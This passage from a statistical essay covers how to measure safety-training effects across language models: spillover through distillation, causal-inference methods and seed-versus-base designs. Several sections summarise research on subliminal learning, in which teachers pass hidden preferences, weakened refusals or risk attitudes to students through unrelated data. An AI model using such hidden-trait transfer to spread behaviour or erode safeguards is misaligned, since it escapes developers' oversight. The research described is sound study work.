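To allow for spillover, we can write model i's outcome as Yᵢ(t, s). Here t is 1 if the model's own developer applied the intervention and 0 if not, and s is the model's *exposure* to other developers' interventions. In the simplest case, s is 1 if the model learned from a treated model and 0 if it didn't.

Epidemiologists have the same problem, because vaccinating some people also protects others. Hudgens and Halloran (2008), in *Toward Causal Inference With Interference*, distinguished several effects for such cases. In their definitions, exposure is the share of a person's group that is vaccinated. *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* gives these definitions as formulas.

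Suppose every model would help with 20 percent of dangerous requests without any safety training. Half the developers apply an intervention that lowers this by 6 points, to 14 percent. The other developers train partly on the treated models' outputs, which lowers their rates by 3 points, to 17 percent. Training on other treated models' outputs does not lower a treated model's rate any further.

| Effect | Comparison | Value (points) |
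|---|---|---|
| Direct effect without exposure | Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) | 14 − 20 = −6 |
| Direct effect with exposure | Y(1,1) − Y(0,1) | 14 − 17 = −3 |
| Spillover effect on an untreated model | Y(0,1) − Y(0,0) | 17 − 20 = −3 |
| Total effect | Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) | 14 − 20 = −6 |
| Overall effect | Average of all models − Y(0,0) | 15.5 − 20 = −4.5 |

The total effect is the spillover effect plus the direct effect with exposure.

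A tester who compares treated with untreated models finds a difference of −3. This is the right number for a developer who will distil from treated models anyway and wants to know what its own safety training would add. Where there is no spillover, the training has twice that effect. A regulator could also underestimate the overall effect by assuming that the training lowered the rates of the treated half of the models by 3 points and did nothing to the rest. That would imply an average fall of 1.5 points, when the actual fall was 4.5.

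Spillover can make an intervention look stronger as well as weaker. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) separates spillover from treated to untreated units from spillover among treated units. If developers who use safety training also prefer safety-trained teacher models, their own models might improve by 3 extra points while the untreated models gain nothing. The comparison would then show −9, which exaggerates the direct effect.

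The twelve-model table came with the assumption that no model had learned from another's outputs. Without that assumption, the within-base estimate of −3 has at least two explanations. The training may lower harmful compliance by 3 points on average and have no effect on untreated models. Or it may lower it by 6 points on average, while exposure to treated models' outputs lowers the rate of every untreated model by 3. In that case, the untreated models on A, B and C would have averaged 13, 33 and 24 percent instead of 10, 30 and 21 if nobody had used the training. Nobody observed those rates, so both explanations fit all twelve scores equally well.

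When every untreated model is exposed to an intervention, a regression can't separate the intervention's direct effect from its spillover effect. If β is the direct effect without exposure and γ is the spillover effect, the difference between the treated and untreated groups is β − γ. A difference of −3 could mean a direct effect of −3 with no spillover, or a direct effect of −6 with a spillover effect of −3. To separate the two, a researcher needs either untreated models that were not exposed or outside evidence about how much a student model inherits.

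### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a teacher's trait from text that has nothing to do with the trait, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment in these steps:

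1. Give a model an instruction to love a certain animal. This model is the teacher.
2. Have the teacher continue 30,000 lists of numbers, remove any reply that breaks the format or refers to the animal, and keep 10,000.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on these lists.
4. Fine-tune another copy on lists from a model that never had the instruction. This is the control.
5. Ask both students for their favourite animal.

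Students generally named their teacher's animal more often than the control did. The replication also tested other preferences. In the most extreme case, a student built on Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump in about 78 percent of its answers, compared with 0.06 percent for the control. But the same base model became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on the corresponding lists, and Ministral-8B showed almost no effect for any preference.

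Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different random weights. They also had a theoretical reason to expect this, because under certain conditions, training on a teacher's outputs moves a student towards the teacher if both began with the same weights. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the effect as most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model. If a shared base were necessary, this kind of spillover would occur only between models with the same base, which would make it much easier to study.

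Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found weaker transfer between models that don't share a base. They used small models, mostly from the Pythia series, whose starting weights and order of training data they could compare. They measured how likely each student was to name the teacher's favorite animal and counted the students that scored higher than every control.

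| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The medians leave out every student that failed to beat the controls, so they overstate the typical gain across bases. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models also often came after so much training that the students had become worse at predicting ordinary text.

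Transfer was more reliable when the student learned from the teacher's next-token probabilities instead of finished text. The preference then passed to the student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. A company distilling a competitor's model through a publicly available service often can't get these probabilities, so the results for finished text are probably the better guide to spillover between developers.

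Researchers also disagree about whether the effect depends on how students are trained. Most of these experiments use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the effect results from using LoRA, but Tang and colleagues also got transfer when they trained all the weights.

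### Does safety behaviour survive distillation?

Favourite animals are a convenient trait to measure, but a study of safety training needs to know about refusals. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, weakened a teacher's refusals by altering its internal signals as it answered, and then distilled it using only harmless prompts. They compared the student with a control student of the unaltered teacher and calculated

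transfer ratio = (student's rate − control student's rate) / (altered teacher's rate − unaltered teacher's rate),

where each rate is the percentage of 100 harmful requests that got an unsafe answer.

For Qwen2.5-7B, the strongest alteration raised the teacher's rate by 88 points, from 4 to 92 percent. The student's rate was 60 percent, 54 points above the control's 6 percent, so the ratio was 54/88 = 0.61. For Llama-2-7B, when the teacher's rate rose from 1 to 45 percent, the student's reached only 5 percent, compared with 2 percent for the control. The student's rate rose much only when the teacher's was above 90 percent, with ratios of 0.25 and 0.32. A single ratio may therefore not describe a model, because the fraction that passes on can depend on how much the teacher changed.

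The invented effects of −6 and −3 imply a ratio of 0.5, which is inside this range. But each student in that study was built on the same model as its teacher, and the effect that transferred was a loss of refusals. A gain may not transfer at the same rate.

In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) tested whether a teacher model's attitude to risk transfers to students built on different base models. They trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept risks to people when avoiding them would conflict with a business goal, and another copy to avoid those risks. They then had both copies answer the same science and reasoning questions and trained students on only the correct answers. In new scenarios, the risk-accepting teacher chose the harmless option 24.9 percent of the time, and the risk-avoiding teacher chose it 56.3 percent of the time. Qwen2.5-7B chose it 31.0 percent of the time after learning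 from the first teacher and 58.7 percent after learning from the second. For IBM's Granite-4.1-8B, the figures were 28.1 and 51.5 percent.

The two Qwen teachers differed by 31.4 points, and their students differed by 27.7 points for Qwen2.5 and 23.5 for Granite, so most of the difference reached students with other base models. Less of it transferred from a pair of teachers built on Mistral's model, and with Granite as the student there was little difference. About 2 percent of the tokens accounted for a substantial part of the effect. At these positions the two Qwen teachers would have produced different next tokens, often ordinary words that a person reading the answers wouldn't notice. Leaving these tokens out of training reduced the difference to 9.5 points for Granite but only to 19.6 for Qwen2.5.

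Tang and Yen found no consistent effect on two benchmarks of harmful requests. This is weak evidence that refusals don't transfer, because the teachers themselves barely differed on those benchmarks. On one, the two Qwen teachers complied with 5.5 and 5.0 percent of requests.

Hasan (2026), in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, distilled a larger Qwen model into a smaller one and reports that the two agreed on whether to refuse 86 to 88 percent of the time. The figure was about the same with 500 training answers as with 4,000. We can't tell how much of this agreement came from distillation without knowing how often the smaller model agreed with the larger one beforehand.

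Anthropic gave no measurements for its claim that models distilled from Claude are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards, but there is some reason to expect distilled models to be less safe. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on harmless tasks can erode refusals that the student model already had.

Safety training can spill over from a teacher to a student even if the student becomes less safe during distillation. Suppose a student helps with 20 percent of dangerous requests before distillation. Any training on ordinary tasks weakens its refusals, so learning from an untreated teacher, one without the safety training, would raise this to 25 percent. Learning from a treated teacher raises it to only 22 percent. The teacher's safety training therefore lowered the student's rate by 3 percentage points, but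 someone who compares the student only before and after distillation would see a 2-point rise and conclude that the teacher's safeguards were lost. The control for measuring spillover should be a student of an untreated teacher, as in the experiments on subliminal learning.

Spillover may also affect traits other than the one the teacher's developer changed. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that training on a teacher's outputs can make a student more likely to show related traits as well as the teacher's own. For instance, a tester who measures only refusals could miss a change in how often students warn people about risks.

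### Recording who was exposed

If a researcher knows which models learned from which, exposure can go into the regression. Aronow and Samii (2013), in *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference*, call the rule for calculating it an *exposure mapping*:

Dᵢ = f(z, θᵢ),

where z lists which models had the intervention, θᵢ describes model i's links to other models, and Dᵢ is the resulting exposure, including the model's own treatment. For language models, the rule could record whether the model's own developer, its parent's developer and its teacher's developer each used safety training. That gives 2³ = 8 conditions, which is too many for twelve models. A simpler rule adds up the treated teachers, perhaps weighted by how much each one contributed, into a dose S. The regression is then

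y = α_b + βT + γS + e,

with α_b again a separate intercept for each base. *Exposure effects are not automatically useful for policymaking* (2024) uses a similar linear model, in which an outcome depends on a unit's own treatment and on how many of its neighbours had the treatment.

Suppose we learn from the records for the twelve models that two of the six untreated models had no treated teacher, the one on B at 31 percent and the one on C at 22 percent. The other four had a treated teacher, and for simplicity we assume that no treated model had one. The regression then gives a direct effect of −4.2 points and a spillover effect of −1.8 points, each with a standard error of 0.8. Two untreated models without a treated teacher are barely enough to separate the effects, since the 95 percent interval for spillover runs from −3.6 to 0.1, which includes zero. Base A's only untreated model had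 a treated teacher, so A's models don't help separate the effects.

Aronow and Samii's method requires a correct exposure mapping, meaning that a model's outcome is the same under any two patterns of treatment that give it the same exposure. Unrecorded links break this condition. If the true rates are 20 percent for unexposed models and 17 percent for exposed ones, and half of the models recorded as untreated and unexposed actually had a treated teacher, the group recorded as unexposed averages 18.5 percent. The estimated direct effect is then −4.5 percentage points instead of −6, and the estimated spillover is −1.5 instead of −3. Since tests for distillation miss some real links, both estimates will usually be too close to zero.

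Long chains of distillation cause a similar error. *Estimating Causal Effects Under Interference Using Bayesian Generalized Propensity Scores* (2018) describes a common simplification that counts only direct links. Suppose an intervention raises a model's score by 6 points and each round of distillation passes on half of the previous gain. The model's student gains 3 points and a second model distilled from that student gains 1.5, but a mapping that counts only direct links would record the second model as unexposed. König, Kazmi and colleagues tested only one round of distillation, and they name accumulation over several rounds as an open question.

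Even when all the links between models are known, developers choose their teacher models, so exposure to an intervention isn't assigned at random. Aronow and Samii had an easier case in an experiment on reducing conflict in schools, where researchers picked the participating students at random. They could therefore calculate each student's probability of having a friend in the programme, and weight each observation by one divided by the probability of the exposure that student actually had. For models, suppose a separate coin flip decides whether each possible teacher model gets safety training. A student model with one teacher has a 1/2 chance of being unexposed, so it counts twice if it is unexposed. With three teachers, the chance falls to 1/8 and an unexposed student model counts eight times.

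Nobody knows these probabilities for real models, and some are zero, because a model without a teacher can't be exposed through distillation. If careful developers prefer safety-trained teachers, the student models will look safer partly because of their developers' care, and the estimated spillover will be too large.

A regulator also can't determine from γ alone what one more adoption would achieve. Suppose safety training lowers the treated model's rate by 6 points and the rate of each of its untreated students by 3. If the model has four such students, the adoption lowers the five models' rates by a total of 6 + 4 × 3 = 18 points, compared with 6 if nobody distils the model. A regulator with limited time should probably start with the models that have the most students.

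### Assuming that spillover stays within groups

Vaccine researchers often make a simpler assumption, called *partial interference*, that people affect others in their own group but nobody outside it. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* explains how this fits a two-stage trial, in which researchers randomly decide which groups will get more vaccine and then randomly choose who gets it in each group. Unvaccinated people in the two kinds of group differ only in exposure, so comparing them gives the spillover effect. Researchers need to know who belongs to which group, but not who met whom.

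The natural group for models is the base family. If interventions spread only through weights, a researcher could measure spillover by comparing untreated models in families where half the developers use safety training with models in families where none do. With the invented rates, the two groups would average 17 and 20 percent, a spillover of −3 percentage points.

Distillation breaks the assumption because it can connect any two families. Suppose a third of the models in the families without safety training were distilled from a treated model in another family. Those families then average 19 percent harmful compliance instead of 20, so the spillover seems to be −2 percentage points instead of −3, and the total effect −5 instead of −6. The bias is towards zero as long as spillover lowers harmful compliance. Tang and Yen's results suggest that this bias can matter in practice, since Granite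 took on most of the difference between two Qwen teachers.

A researcher can merge model families connected by distillation so that an intervention's effects stay within one group. But a popular teacher model may have students in most families, and Anthropic's distillation allegations alone would link several Chinese developers to Claude. Merging could then leave a single group, with no unexposed group for comparison.

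### When developers copy a recipe at different dates

After one developer publishes a recipe, usually some others copy it within months, and the rest copy it later or never. If each developer releases several models over time, a researcher can use *difference-in-differences*, which subtracts the change in scores among developers that didn't adopt the recipe from the change among those that did. This removes permanent differences between developers and trends that affect them all equally. The method requires adoption dates, scores on the same requests before and after adoption, and the assumption that both groups' scores would have changed by the same amount without the recipe.

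With spillover, the developers that didn't adopt are contaminated controls. Suppose again that the recipe lowers harmful compliance by 6 points and that, once the first treated models are available, untreated models gain 3 by training on their outputs. These are the average rates over three generations of models:

| Developers | First generation (%) | Second generation (%) | Third generation (%) |
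|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt in the second generation | 20 | 14 | 14 |
| Adopt in the third generation | 20 | 17 | 14 |
| Never adopt | 20 | 17 | 17 |

Between the first and second generations, the early adopters' rate falls by 6 points and the never-adopters' by 3, a difference of −3. Between the second and third, the late adopters' rate falls by 3 points and the never-adopters' stays the same, again a difference of −3. Using the early adopters as the control for the late ones also gives −3. All three comparisons give half of the direct effect without exposure, so their agreement doesn't show that the estimate is correct.

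The bias can also vary between comparisons. If the early adopters began training on other treated models in the third generation and gained another 3 points, using them as the control for the late adopters would give an estimated effect of zero. *Difference-in-Differences Estimation with Spatial Spillovers* (2021) points out that when adoption is staggered, the usual regression is a weighted sum of such comparisons. The regression's bias is the sum of their biases with the same weights, so its direction is much harder to predict than with a single adoption date.

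That paper's remedy is to include exposure in the calculation. Here, the researcher would estimate each developer's usual level and the trend over time using only models that were neither treated nor exposed, then predict what the other models would have scored without treatment or exposure. Every model after the first generation in the table is treated or exposed, so the researcher can't yet use this method to separate spillover from general progress, and either could explain the never-adopters' 3-point fall.

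Comparison with a group of developers that never distil from anyone can help separate spillover from progress. If their rate stays at 20 percent, the 3-point fall is spillover. If their rate also falls to 17, the fall is progress, and the recipe's direct effect is only −3 points. But developers that never distil are probably unusual. If they are mostly large companies whose models would have become safer faster anyway, the method will count some of the spillover as progress and again underestimate the effect.

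*Identification and Estimation of Staggered Difference-in-Differences with Network Spillovers* (2026) compares trends among units with the same exposure, so it doesn't need unexposed never-adopters. In the table, the late adopters and the never-adopters are both exposed in the second and third generations, so comparing them gives a sound estimate, −3, of what the recipe adds for a developer that is already exposed. This comparison can't show what the recipe would do without exposure.

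All these methods depend on dating the exposure correctly. A student whose developer collected the teacher's answers in March can't have learned from safety training that the teacher received in June, even if the student was released in December. Marking that student as exposed would make spillover look weaker. A different error occurs when a developer uses the recipe without disclosing it and its models are counted as controls. Those models are actually treated, so the miscount makes the recipe look less effective.

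### Bounds when exposure is unknown

Often nobody outside the companies knows which models learned from which. *Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference* (2025) shows that in such cases the standard design identifies only the contrast between two effects, not either effect separately. With some added assumptions, a researcher can find a range for each effect.

Let p be the share of untreated models that were exposed and r the transfer ratio, γ/β. If treated models gain nothing from exposure, the observed difference is

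g = β − pγ = β(1 − pr), so β = g / (1 − pr).

For an observed difference of −3 points and the highest and lowest ratios that König, Kazmi and colleagues found for heavily altered teachers, the direct effect without exposure would be:

| Share of untreated models exposed | r = 0.25 | r = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Half | −3.4 | −4.3 |
| All | −4.0 | −7.7 |

If the researcher knows nothing about p and accepts any r from 0 to 0.61, the direct effect is between −3.0 and −7.7. If half of all models had the intervention, the average change across the field would be β(1 + pr)/2, which ranges from −1.5 to −6.2. The largest average change is about 4.1 times the smallest in size, compared with 2.6 times for the direct effect, because spillover both hides part of the direct effect and adds to the overall effect.

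These ranges assume that the within-base estimate of −3 is exact. Its 95 percent interval, based on the twelve models, was −4.6 to −1.4, and including that uncertainty widens the range for the direct effect to between −11.8 and −1.4.

The range of possible direct effects depends heavily on the limit set on r. If r could be as high as 1 and every untreated model might be exposed, the formula would set no limit on the direct effect, and the only remaining limit would be that rates can't exceed 100 percent. If learning from a treated model made students comply with more dangerous requests, r would be negative and the observed difference would exaggerate the direct effect. With r = −0.2 and every untreated model exposed, a difference of −3 would correspond to a direct effect of −2.5.

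## Experiments that repeat an intervention on several base models

A researcher with enough computing power can post-train two copies of each of several base models, one with the intervention and one without it, and compare the copies. Every method so far uses models that other people have already trained, so the researcher has to guess at ancestry, developers' habits and who learned from whom. In this experiment the researcher knows the ancestry, and careful developers can't select themselves into the treated group. There is also no spillover, because the untreated copies never learn from the treated ones.

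### Each base as its own control

Statisticians call this design *crossed* because every base model gets both versions of the training. Chance affects each training run, so the researcher repeats it with several *seeds*, numbers that determine details such as the order of the examples. Seeds are *nested* in bases because seed 1 on base A and seed 1 on base B share only the number.

For a model trained on base b, with t equal to 1 if it had the intervention and 0 if not, the outcome is

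y = α_b + (β + δ_b)t + e.

α_b is the base's own level, β is the average effect, δ_b is the amount by which the effect on base b differs from that average, and e is the luck of the training run. Subtracting the untreated average ȳ₀ from the treated average ȳ₁ gives

D_b = β + δ_b + (ē₁ − ē₀).

The base's level α_b has dropped out. With B bases and S seeds for each version of the training, the average of the D_b has variance

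σ_δ²/B + 2σ_seed²/(BS),

where σ_δ² measures how much the effect varies between bases. More seeds shrink only the second term.

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) used this cancellation to measure how much a benchmark score rises when the answers leak into training. Singh created 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four options. The right option is an invented fact that no model could work out, so a model that hasn't seen the answers should be right 25 percent of the time. For each base model and programming language, Singh trained copy A on the answers to half the tasks and copy B on the other half.

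Let a be the accuracy that the base would have on a task without any training, g_A and g_B the general effects of training on the two copies, and τ the effect of seeing the answer. The exposed copy minus the unexposed copy is then

- for tasks whose answers copy A saw: (a + g_A + τ) − (a + g_B) = τ + g_A − g_B
- for tasks whose answers copy B saw: (a + g_B + τ) − (a + g_A) = τ + g_B − g_A

Base accuracy cancels in each line. The halves are the same size, so averaging the lines also cancels any general difference between the copies and leaves τ.

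| Base model | Language | Unexposed (%) | Exposed (%) | Effect (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | SQL | 24.8 | 28.1 | 3.2 | 2.8 to 3.7 |
| Mistral 7B | Python | 24.7 | 31.9 | 7.2 | 5.7 to 8.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | SQL | 25.0 | 35.7 | 10.7 | 9.9 to 11.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Python | 25.0 | 29.2 | 4.3 | 3.0 to 5.6 |

Leaked answers raised the score in all four cases. Gemma gained more on SQL and Mistral gained more on Python, so neither base was consistently more sensitive. Singh also used different settings in the four cases. For example, the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, was 1.8 for Gemma on SQL and 0.7 in the other three. Some of the variation in the effect could come from these settings instead of the bases.

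The narrow intervals come from resampling the tasks. Singh trained each copy only once, so the intervals don't include variation between training seeds, as the paper acknowledges. They describe these eight trained copies well, but the effect measured after training again could easily fall outside them.

### What 150 small models show about chance

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much chance in training affects refusals. Chang and colleagues started from 75 base models of one billion parameters each, which an earlier project called DataDecide had pretrained on 25 data recipes (choices of text sources and filters) with three seeds per recipe. They gave every base model the same safety training twice, once with each of two post-training seeds, which produced 150 models. Each of these models then answered 3,212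 harmful requests 20 times each. The requests were worded to get around refusals, and another model judged which answers were refusals.

For every pair of models, they correlated the rates of non-refusal across the requests and corrected for the noise of having only 20 answers.

| What the two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Only the data recipe | 0.811 |
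| Neither | 0.779 |

A new pretraining run on the same data changes the pattern of refusals about five times as much as the additional change from switching the data as well. The new run had the larger effect in all 25 recipes. Fifty random requests were usually enough to identify which of the 75 runs a model came from, with 98 percent accuracy.

Pretraining again from the same seed does not reproduce the same base. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the models twice more from its original seed on their own hardware. After safety training, the reruns and the original correlated at 0.844 on average, much closer to the 0.814 for separate runs on that recipe than to the 0.985 for copies of one run. Graphics processors don't always do arithmetic in the same order, and the tiny differences this causes grow during training. A researcher who wants to use a base as its own control therefore has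 to copy the checkpoint.

These correlations concern which requests a model refuses. Its overall refusal rate depends much more on the data. The recipe accounts for 49 percent of the variance in that rate, the pretraining run for 32 percent and the post-training seed for 19 percent. The 95 percent intervals are wide, from 12 to 70 percent for the recipe and 16 to 59 percent for the run. With a different judge, the shares for recipe, run and seed are 23, 49 and 28 percent. On harmless requests, they are 12, 72 and 16 percent.

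### More bases or more seeds?

In the same study, the standard deviations behind the overall rate are 3.5 points between recipes, 2.7 between pretraining runs of one recipe and 2.1 between post-training seeds. If a researcher estimates a recipe's average rate from B base models with S post-training seeds each, the variance of the estimate is

Var = σ²_base/B + σ²_seed/(BS).

| Base models | Seeds on each | Models in total | Standard error (points) |
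|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.44 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 2.93 |
| 1 | unlimited | unlimited | about 2.7 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.43 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1.99 |
| 12 | 1 | 12 | about 1 |

Two models on different bases give a smaller standard error than four on the same base, though the intervals around those two standard errors overlap. Adding seeds on one base cannot bring the standard error much below 2.7 points, which is a serious limit when the recipes themselves differ by a standard deviation of only 3.5. Chang and colleagues found that comparing two recipes using one model from each reversed the order given by the six-model averages 23.4 percent of the time.

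The formula applies to interventions in pretraining, such as filtering the text, which produce a new base, so the treated and untreated models can't share one. For safety training, the crossed design gives a smaller standard error. If one treated and one untreated model are trained on separate bases from the same recipe, the standard error of their difference is √2 × 3.44, or 4.9 points. If both start from the same checkpoint, the variation between bases cancels and the standard error is √2 × 2.1, or 3.0 points.

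That figure leaves out any variation in the effect between bases. Suppose the effect has a standard deviation of 4 points across bases, and results vary between seeds as much as they do in these models. Training ten seeds of each version on three bases takes 60 models and gives a standard error of 2.4 points. Training one seed of each version on six bases takes 12 models and gives a smaller standard error of 2.0 points.

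Cost can change the answer. If a new base costs c_base and each post-training run costs c_seed, the cheapest way to reach a given precision uses about

S = √[(c_base/c_seed) × (σ²_seed/σ²_base)]

seeds on each base. In Chang and colleagues' accounts, pretraining a model took about 745 hours on an H200 processor, and post-training and testing one took about 32. That gives S ≈ 3.8, so someone who has to pretrain their own bases should use about four seeds on each. Someone who can download the bases pays almost nothing for another one, and should use as many bases as possible with one seed each. It is still worth running a second seed on a few of them, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the effect varies between bases or the training runs were just lucky and unlucky.

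### When the base changes the result

The base model can affect the outcome without changing the intervention's effect. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) studied where models get cognitive biases, such as judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Fine-tuning had moved T5-11B from −0.03 to 0.50 and OLMo-7B from 0.04 to −0.32 on one measure of this bias, which runs from −1 to 1. But the developers had fine-tuned the two models on different instruction data, so either the data or the base could explain the difference.

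Itzhak and colleagues trained two base models, OLMo and T5, on each of two instruction datasets separately, with three seeds per combination, and scored the resulting models on 32 biases. Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned on two shared datasets showed the same pattern. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of pretraining text.

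This is good evidence that comparing models across bases can mislead, but it doesn't show that the effect of changing the instruction data depends on the base. If one base scored 0.3 higher than the other whichever dataset was used, and switching datasets added 0.1 on both, the models would group by base even though the effect of the switch was the same for both.

Reinforcement learning on mathematics gives a clearer case of an effect that varies across base models. In 2025 Shao and colleagues rewarded answers at random rather than for being correct. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewarding correct answers. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of problems.

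Researchers disagree about why. *Checking the Checkers* describes three explanations:

- The training algorithm limits, or clips, how far one update can move the model. With random rewards, this clipping may strengthen habits the model already has, such as reasoning in the style of computer code, which happen to help Qwen.
- Qwen may have seen the test. Given the first 60 percent of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 percent of the problems, and Llama 3.1-8B only 3.8 percent. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
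- Stronger models may simply benefit more. On this account, the bias from clipping is too small to matter, and some models outside the Qwen family gain too.

Later work hasn't settled the question. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with spurious rewards makes Qwen2.5 retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are. It also notes that Qwen's technical report acknowledges possible contamination from the MATH dataset.

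*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tested two checkpoints from a single OLMo 2 training run. The earlier one had been trained on 3,896 billion tokens, and the later one on only 5 billion more, from the next stage of training. Both were then trained on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. The later checkpoint gained more on average, and its gains varied more. Luck in which answers were rewarded can't explain this difference, so even two versions of one base model can respond differently to the same training.

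The Qwen result also shows why the choice of control matters. The model gained 29.1 points after training with correct rewards, but this was only 7.7 points more than a copy gained from the same training with random rewards. That copy is the right control for measuring the effect of correct rewards. In a study of safety training, the control copy should likewise get the same amount of ordinary training.

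Refusals can vary just as widely. In *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) used their SafeTune software to measure how harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals. They fine-tuned four safety-trained models and recorded the average refusal rate on seven benchmarks.

| Model | Refusal rate before (%) | Change after mathematics (points) | After code | After general instructions |
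|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3 | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1 | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1 | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5 | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 |

Training on code left Qwen's refusals almost unchanged but nearly eliminated those of the smaller Llama. Training on general instructions weakened refusals in all four models by roughly similar amounts. Each figure comes from a single run, so a gap like the one between −22.9 and −29.2 could be chance, though the gap between −0.3 and −64.5 almost certainly isn't. The effects also differed between the two Llamas, which share ancestry because Meta reused layers of the larger model in the smaller one.

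Chang and colleagues also ran a crossed experiment on safety training. They replaced the safety examples with the same number from other public sources, using base models from three data recipes. The rate of non-refusal fell, contrary to their expectation, from 49 to 25 percent on the first recipe, from 52 to 36 percent on the second and from 52 to 38 percent on the third.

The size of that fall is doubtful because the judge makes mistakes. In a check against human labels, only 53 percent of the answers that the judge counted as non-refusals were actually non-refusals, averaged over all 25 recipes. With the new safety examples, the figure was 76 percent. If both figures hold for the first recipe, the true fall there was about 5 points instead of 24, but the check covered too few answers from that recipe to be sure. A crossed design cancels only what is the same in both copies, so it doesn't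 cancel the judge's errors if the intervention changes how often the judge is wrong.

Some interventions do seem to work across several base models. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned small code models to stop inventing functions and variables that don't exist. It applied the same recipe to two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, to StarCoder2 and to CodeLlama, and calls the recipe "base-model-agnostic". That is reasonable if it means the recipe helps on every base tested, but the size of the gain differed. Accuracy on the main benchmark rose by 18.8 points for the 7B Qwen model and 12.8 for the 3B one, which also got slightly worse at general code completion.

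### Pooling the effects

In the twelve-model table, safety training changed harmful compliance by −2 points on base A, −4 on B and −3 on C. Their mean is −3 and their standard deviation, s, is 1. If we treat these as three exact draws from a normal distribution of effects, the 95 percent interval for the average effect is

−3 ± 4.30 × s/√3, or −5.5 to −0.5.

The multiplier is 4.30 instead of the usual 1.96 because three bases say little about how much the effect varies. A developer who is about to use a new base needs a *prediction interval*, which should contain the effect on that one base:

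−3 ± 4.30 × s × √(1 + 1/3), or about −8 to +2.

So the training probably works on average, but it could plausibly harm the next base model. If the mean and standard deviation stayed the same, testing more base models would narrow the intervals as follows.

| Number of bases | Interval for the average effect | Prediction interval for a new base |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −5.5 to −0.5 | −8.0 to 2.0 |
| 5 | −4.2 to −1.8 | −6.0 to 0.0 |
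| 10 | −3.7 to −2.3 | −5.4 to −0.6 |
| Very many | −3.0 | −5.0 to −1.0 |

The prediction interval never shrinks to a point because the calculation assumes that the effect varies between bases. The fixed-effect interval for the same models was narrower, from −4.6 to −1.4, because it describes only the three bases in the table.

The three effects are probably not exact. Each comes from four models, and the spread among models on one base gives each effect a standard error of about 1.1 to 1.3 points. Even if the true effect were −3 on all three bases, the estimates would typically differ at least as much as −2, −4 and −3 do. A standard random-effects meta-analysis, which subtracts this noise, would therefore estimate that the effect doesn't vary between bases. Its prediction interval would be hardly wider than its interval for the average. That prediction interval would be too narrow, because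 three noisy estimates can't rule out a good deal of real variation. Running more seeds on each base would show how much of the spread between the three effects is noise.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested whether safety training works better when the examples run from easy to hard. It used three seeds on each of three base models, starting from versions without built-in safeguards. The rate of harmful responses was lower than with ordinary safety training by 8.2 points on Llama-3-8B, 24.8 on Qwen3-8B and 7.7 on Yi-1.5-9B, an average of 13.6. The method had the lowest rate on every base model and all three benchmarks.

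If we treat the three reductions as we treated A, B and C, the interval for the average effect runs from a fall of 38 points to a rise of 11. That seems too pessimistic, given how consistent the direction was. Part of the problem is that the reductions are measured in percentage points. After ordinary safety training, the models gave harmful responses 22, 38 and 10 percent of the time, so Yi, at 10 percent, couldn't have improved by 24.8 points. In relative terms the reductions are 37, 65 and 75 percent, and Yi benefits most instead of least. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the results, because it affects both the average and how much the effect seems to vary between base models.

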